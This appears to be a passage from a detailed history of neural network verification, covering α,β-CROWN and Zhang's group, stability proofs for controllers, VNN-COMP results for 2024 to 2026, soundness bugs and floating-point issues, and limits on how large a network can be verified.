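Zhang probably gave the Illinois lecture, *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, in autumn 2022, because its abstract mentions the team's win in that year's competition.

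Zhang updated his lectures as the research advanced. In 2020 he taught only CROWN, by 2021 he had added complete verification, and the Illinois abstract covers β-CROWN and the open problems. The students came from several fields, including hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a heater and its thermostat. Researchers had been proving properties of these systems long before neural networks became common.

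Zhang also presented α,β-CROWN in a seminar at the Information Sciences Institute in California. In the abstract, Zhang said it was up to 100 to 1,000 times faster than traditional verifiers running on ordinary processors. Compared with BaBSR, β-CROWN achieved a speedup in that range on only one of its three test networks, where it was about 480 times faster on average.

### Workshops

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted workshops on formal verification in 2022 and 2023. The first had six invited talks, a panel discussion and 23 papers. Zhang appears once in ICML's programme, as a co-author of a talk on NN4SysBench, a benchmark of neural networks that help run computer systems. The programme does not list the organisers.

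Suman Jana presented α-CROWN and β-CROWN there in an invited talk titled *Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound*. Gagandeep Singh, one of the developers of DeepPoly, spoke about reusing proofs from one verification problem in another, and Changliu Liu spoke about robotics.

The papers covered much more than image classifiers. Some were about fairness, privacy, poisoned training data or the reliability of explanations, and one was about whether quantum computers could help with verification. Stanley Bak and Dung Tran reported that the neural-network version of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, was unsafe. They analysed the network and the moving aircraft together, as a loop in which each affects the other.

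According to the abstract of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, the workshop had eight invited speakers and ten organisers from several institutions. The abstract does not name them.

Zhang helped organise the workshop *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* at the NeurIPS conference on 9 December 2022. Its page lists him first of six organisers, with Linyi Li, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li. They wanted to bring together researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. An interview with Zhang, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, also credits him with helping to organise a workshop on socially responsible machine learning at the ICLR conference that year. AI2050 is a fellowship programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which funded part of his research. Zhang told the interviewer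 that the two workshops included "a few papers" on verification.

### A monograph for programming-language researchers

Zhang is the last of eight authors on *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a 2025 monograph led by Gagandeep Singh. All but one worked at Illinois. The monograph appeared in a series on programming languages that also includes Aws Albarghouthi's introduction to neural network verification.

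Programming-language researchers can approach neural network verification through abstract interpretation, which is familiar to them. An analyser follows a simple shape containing all possible values through a program, instead of following each value separately. Each operation needs a rule that turns a shape containing its inputs into one containing its outputs, and if every rule is sound, so is the whole analysis. In these terms, DeepPoly differs from interval arithmetic mainly in its shape, which adds two linear inequalities relating each neuron to earlier ones.

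### Stability proofs for control engineers

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026) is a tutorial for control engineers. Zhang is the last of its five authors, all from Illinois. Everett (2021), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already introduced robustness verification in a tutorial and extended it to systems with neural-network controllers. Li and colleagues concentrate on one tool and supply code for each kind of problem.

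A controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers often want to prove that the system is stable, which means it settles at a chosen resting state, the equilibrium. The standard method uses a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy and is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling by a fixed proportion, the system must approach the equilibrium.

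In one of the tutorial's examples, the state x has two components, each between −2 and 2, and V has to fall by at least a tenth at every step. If g(x) is the next state, the condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9 V(x).

Moving everything to one side gives the function F(x) = V(g(x)) − 0.9 V(x), which must not be positive. F contains the controller, a model of the system's motion and two copies of V, and several of these may be neural networks. auto_LiRPA handles F like any other computational graph. The user runs α,β-CROWN to prove that F(x) < 0.000001 for every state in the box.

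The small tolerance is there because F is exactly zero at the equilibrium, where the strict inequality F(x) < 0 would fail. V is certain to decrease only while a tenth of it exceeds 0.000001, or while V is above 0.00001. This slightly weakens the result, because the proof shows that the system gets very close to the equilibrium but not that it converges to it.

A system with one state variable is enough to show the bounding and splitting. Let x lie in [−2, 2], let each step halve it, so that g(x) = 0.5x, and let V(x) = |x|. Then

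F(x) = |0.5x| − 0.9|x|.

This equals −0.4|x|, so the condition holds, but the verifier bounds the two absolute values separately. Over the whole interval, the best upper line for |0.5x| is the constant 1. Taking 0 as the lower line for |x| gives F(x) ≤ 1, and no other line does better. This bound is inconclusive, so the verifier splits the interval at 0. Both absolute values are linear on each half, with F(x) = 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x on the right and F(x) = 0.4x on the left. F(x) is therefore never positive on either half, which completes the proof.

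Here the verifier splits the input set, whereas β-CROWN splits neurons. Splitting inputs works badly for images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce 2^784 boxes, but halving the ranges of two state variables produces only four. The verifier can split the variable with the largest product of range width and coefficient size in the linear bound. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

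A proof that V falls throughout the box does not establish stability, because a step from near the edge could carry the system outside, where the proof does not apply. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or F(x) ≤ 0 and the next state is also in the box. If the system starts in the box with V below ρ, its next state is also in the box and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies at every later step. All such starting states belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system settles at the equilibrium. In the one-variable example, ρ = 2 certifies every starting point strictly between −2 and 2.

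The condition also makes verification easier, because the verifier can discard any small box in which V is at least ρ throughout, whatever the controller does there. Without this exemption, an engineer would have to prove that V falls even in the corners of the larger box, where it may not.

The tutorial applies the same approach to other properties. Bounding g over a box of states gives a box that contains every possible next state. A barrier function can show that a system never leaves a safe region. Unknown disturbances can enter as extra input variables. For continuous-time systems, the condition involves the gradient of V, so auto_LiRPA adds the gradient's computation to the graph and bounds the gradient too.

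Li and colleagues also let users run scripts written for dReal, an older solver for nonlinear inequalities, in α,β-CROWN by changing the import line. They describe their tool as much more scalable than dReal, but give no timings for the two. Their only speed comparison is between two training methods. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, including the verifier's bounds in training made the result five times faster to verify than training on counterexamples.

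### Zhang's case for verification

In the interview with AI2050, Zhang called verification "essential" for an aircraft or a medical device, because of safety needs or regulations, and "overkill" for advertising and product recommendations. As an example of a useful guarantee, he described an aircraft control system that stays safe when its sensor readings are slightly off. A manufacturer would normally run the verifier before releasing the product, just as it tests other software.

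Zhang argued that a lack of verification tools would keep AI out of critical systems. He also said that in five years verifiers had gone from handling networks of a few hundred neurons to networks of millions, which was enough for practical use in many of these systems. He mentioned collaborations in robotics, control, medicine and aerospace, but did not mention any product in service that depended on a proof.

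Zhang conceded that getting a guarantee is "a very involved process". For a stability proof, engineers need a model of how the system moves, a suitable function V, a box of states and a level ρ. They may also have to retrain the controller and V before the verifier can finish the proof in a reasonable time.

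## Competition, reuse and soundness, 2024 to 2026

α,β-CROWN won its first three competitions as the joint work of several universities. From 2024 to 2026 it became the project of one research group, and it kept winning, though by less each year. Other groups had begun to build on its code or write their own versions of its methods, so any mistake in it now mattered to more people.

### The UIUC team

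Zhang and Zhouxing Shi of UCLA co-led the 2024 entry. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight working members: Zhang, Shi, Kaidi Xu, who was one of the three original developers, a Duke student who was an intern under Zhang, and four people from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC).

A year later, all eight working members were at UIUC (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Xiangru Zhong was the student lead and Zhang the faculty adviser. They kept those roles in 2026 with a team of nine, again all from UIUC. Only Zhong, Zhang and Duo Zhou worked on all three entries. The 2026 competition report still lists five institutions beside the tool's name, probably because the tool contains years of work by people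 elsewhere.

### GenBaB: splitting curved functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves a straight line on each side. No split does this for a sigmoid, a sine or a square. GenBaB, which the team added to its 2024 entry, can split these functions at any value s, with one case for inputs up to s and another for inputs from s upward. Both pieces are still curved, but straight lines fit them more closely than they fit the whole curve.

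Take h(x) = x² − x⁴ on [0, 1], which is never negative, and suppose the aim is to prove that h stays above −0.1. The best upper line for x⁴ on this interval is x, and a tangent gives x² ≥ x − 0.25. Together they give

h(x) ≥ (x − 0.25) − x = −0.25,

which is inconclusive. Splitting at 0.5 and choosing new lines raises the bound to about −0.004 on both halves, and the proof is complete. Splitting at 0.25 instead leaves a bound of about −0.113 on the larger piece, so the verifier would have to split again. GenBaB therefore has to choose a good place to split as well as a good function to split. No finite number of splits would prove h ≥ 0 exactly, because the lines never fit the curve perfectly.

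The 2024 entry also included BICCOS, which makes cutting planes from cases the verifier has already proved. Each proof shows that no counterexample satisfies that case's combination of splits, and the verifier can use this fact in the remaining cases. Unlike some earlier cuts, these don't need an external integer-programming solver.

### Clip-and-Verify: discarding what is already proved

A linear bound that fails to prove a whole case often proves part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shrink the case before the verifier continues. For example, suppose the verifier must prove that g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is non-negative on [−2, 2]. CROWN gives the bound g ≥ 0.5x, whose minimum is −1, so the verifier would normally split. But the bound already proves the property for x ≥ 0, so only [−2, 0] remains to be checked. On that interval ReLU(x) is 0, so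 g = ReLU(x + 1) ≥ 0, which proves the property without a split.

With more than one input, the region still in doubt is a box with a slanted piece cut off, but CROWN's formula needs a whole box. Zhou and colleagues handle this in two ways. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], and only the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 are still in doubt. Relaxed clipping uses the smallest box that contains those points, in which each input ranges over [0, 0.5]. This lowers the upper bound of a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ from 2 to 1. Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge and lowers the bound to 0.5, the neuron's exact maximum over those points.

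Complete clipping attaches a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint, as β-CROWN does for a split neuron. For a single constraint, the best multiplier lies at one of a few breakpoints, so the algorithm can find it by sorting and checking them, without gradient ascent. For several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy.

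The same constraints tighten l and u for hidden neurons. Earlier versions of the verifier mostly computed these ranges once, at the start, because repeating the full calculation for every case was too slow. For one network, the full calculation took 10 seconds per case, while reusing the stored linear bounds on a smaller box took 0.3 seconds.

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems most on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural-network controllers, where the number fell by 96 per cent, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. The verifier proved the same 40 properties as before. On nn4sys, which contains networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time, and relaxed clipping was faster.

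Clipping helped more on problems that had been too hard to verify. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it finished in about 22 hours, and it proved a version with a larger region of attraction in 29 hours.

Progress on image classifiers was uneven. On the digit network CNN-A-Adv, the combined methods raised verified accuracy from β-CROWN's 70.5 per cent to 76.0, just short of the upper limit of 76.5. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, they raised it from 46.5 to 51.5 per cent, far below the limit of 65.

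### Results from 2024 to 2026

From 2024 the organisers divided the benchmarks into a regular track, for those that at least half the teams had voted for, and an extended track for the rest. α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2024, with the maximum 1200 points on the regular one. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came second with 1000.8. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, and CORA lost points in that ranking for correct answers in the wrong format, and the organisers published corrected results separately. In 2025 α,β-CROWN scored 1566.9 out of 1600 on the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1430.2.

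*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. The table shows the top four tools and two lower-placed tools that use CROWN's methods.

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
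| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and Vibecheck 3,108. On the extended track α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points, with Vibecheck on 574 and PyRAT on 478. NeuralSAT would have come third on the regular track without its penalties, nearly all of which came from a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

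### Vibecheck and the narrow margin

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind a verifier whose development began before 2021.

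α,β-CROWN's lead had been shrinking for some time. As a share of the maximum score, it was 34 per cent in 2023, 17 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 3 in 2026. The 2026 lead also rested on few problems. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, and those 14 problems were worth 38.9 points. In the other direction, α,β-CROWN's single incorrect answer cost it about 27 points of its lead.

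α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck came from the 17 of 24 benchmarks that others proposed. On the seven that Zhang's team proposed, Vibecheck scored slightly higher, 646.1 against 643.9.

The result is good evidence that two people with a coding agent can now turn the field's published methods into a competitive verifier in a couple of months. A large, carefully tuned code base therefore gives a leading tool less of an advantage than it used to. The result is weaker evidence about inventing methods, because Vibecheck's makers could draw on nearly a decade of published work. Bak also had experience from building nnenum, an earlier competitor, and from helping to organise the competition.

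α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both got full marks on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so the overall gap of 3 per cent does not show that they are almost equally strong on hard problems. On a new benchmark chosen to include difficult cases, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and Vibecheck 22. Many of the other benchmarks had appeared in earlier years, so teams could tune their tools to them. The organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

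### Who reuses the methods

The clearest reuse is in tools that run code from Zhang's group. SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, first attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN through auto_LiRPA, and never splits a problem. Kaulen wrote it as a teaching example and a baseline, but it still solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems. It solved 149 of 150 on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which suggests that the benchmark has become too easy. NeuralSAT also computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, inside a search procedure borrowed from logic solvers.

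Other developers have rewritten the methods from scratch. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent built Bright in JAX, a numerical library and alternative to PyTorch, and cite the α-CROWN and β-CROWN papers for its bounds. Bright handles only fairly simple ReLU networks so far. Luna reimplements the methods in C++.

MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN since its R2026a release. This makes the verifier accessible to engineers who already design controllers in MATLAB, but its availability doesn't show how many of them use it. MathWorks also helped pay for the computing in the 2026 competition.

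CROWN-Reach used the bounds in ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying control systems, where tools calculate which states a system can reach over time. Zhang's own group developed it, so it is better evidence that the methods work in another field than that outsiders have adopted them.

Similar methods alone are poor evidence of influence. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs, but a tool's linear bounds may come from DeepPoly, which the Zurich group developed independently. The nnenum team describes its linear bounds as similar to "the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach". PyRAT and CORA rely mainly on zonotopes, a different kind of shape for enclosing a network's possible values. Vibecheck is an intermediate case because its makers name α-CROWN as the model for one component but do not list auto_LiRPA among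 its parts.

### Hidden counterexamples

A sound verification method can still have a bug in its implementation. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample that refutes it.

Xingjian Zhou of UCLA and six co-authors, including Zhang and Shi, dealt with this in *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) by building networks whose counterexamples they already knew. They picked a random point near the edge of each input box and trained the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. These aims conflict, since each new round of training can undo the last, so they trained against up to 300 recent attacks at once. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point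 it found.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks Zhou and colleagues examined closely, moving a planted point by an average of less than 0.001 per input was enough to restore the correct label. They mixed in ordinary problems so that a developer could not assume every property was false.

They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of false properties, while the other two did not. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both tools use auto_LiRPA, which treated the distance between patches as always equal to their width and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version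 of Marabou failed on tanh networks and vision Transformers, and its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an external solver.

The shared bug shows a drawback of reuse. For years the competition had relied on disagreements between tools to reveal mistakes, but two verifiers that use the same library can return the same wrong answer. An independent reimplementation such as Bright or Luna is a better check, if its developers did not copy the mistake.

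Zhang's team answered the criticism by proposing a version of SoundnessBench for the competition, where its own verifier could lose points. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result in 2026 was on this benchmark. The published count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so it does not show whether this was a false proof. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on the same benchmark and Vibecheck had none.

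For most benchmarks, the correct answers are still unknown. In 2026 ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-Transformer problems, as Marabou's unsound version had in 2023. α,β-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition could not check them, because rivals found no counterexamples and the benchmark's designers had deliberately removed images on which an attack could succeed. ACT received 100 points and α,β-CROWN 61.5.

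### Real numbers and computer numbers

A verifier without bugs may still prove a property that the network lacks when it runs on a computer. The mathematics of CROWN uses real numbers, while computers usually store 32-bit approximations and round after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value is 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A correct proof that the formula never decreases would therefore not hold for the program that computes it.

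Rounding errors accumulate in a large network and depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which the ONNX file format does not fix. A proof with a wide margin should still hold despite rounding, but one with a margin close to zero may not.

An alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 per cent and wrong ones for 3 per cent, and they performed poorly on anything larger than a single layer. Specialised verifiers are far more capable, but most ignore rounding. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

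Rounding also disrupted the competition's scoring. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one strict and one that allowed an error of 0.000001. α,β-CROWN won both, but NeuralSAT's score differed by 70 points between them.

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample can earn points without refuting another tool's proof. It must lie exactly inside the permitted input set, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample earns full points and any tool that claimed a proof is penalised. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but no other tool is penalised. Under the older rules, a proof and a counterexample for the same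 problem could both count as correct. The organisers acknowledge that their own run also involves rounding, so borderline cases remain.

A more lasting remedy would be to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Branch and bound suits this because a proof could list the splits, with the slopes and multipliers used in each case. A small checker could then recompute each bound with exact arithmetic, so users would not have to trust the search that chose those values. But a proof with 142 million cases would be enormous, so Clip-and-Verify's reduction in subproblems would help by making proofs smaller, in addition to its modest saving in time.

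### How large a network can be verified

The other main criticism is that verification works only on small networks or easy questions. Kaulen tested this by running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out.

Timeout rates varied widely around the average. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, about 1.3 per cent of queries timed out. With changes of up to 2/255, 6.6 per cent timed out for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for a wider one. The wider network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.4 per cent against 83.5), but the verifier proved fewer of its answers robust (60.3 per cent against 66.0). Timeouts may account for some of the gap in proven robustness.

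Kaulen's networks for Tiny ImageNet classify about 42 per cent of images correctly and are provably robust on 28 per cent. The auto_LiRPA team's networks from 2020 reached 28 per cent accuracy and 16 per cent provable robustness at the same permitted change. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary accuracy has risen from 46 to 57 per cent since 2020, but the share of images proved robust has risen only from 33 to 35 per cent.

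The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It also proved 123 of 200 properties on the vision Transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as those Transformers. Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, which depends more on the number of unstable neurons and the size of the input set, but no plausible adjustment for these factors would close a gap this large.

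Small networks are often enough for control systems. The 2026 stability benchmark uses a network with 275 parameters, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of the benchmark's problems. Language tasks are harder to verify. In the competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.
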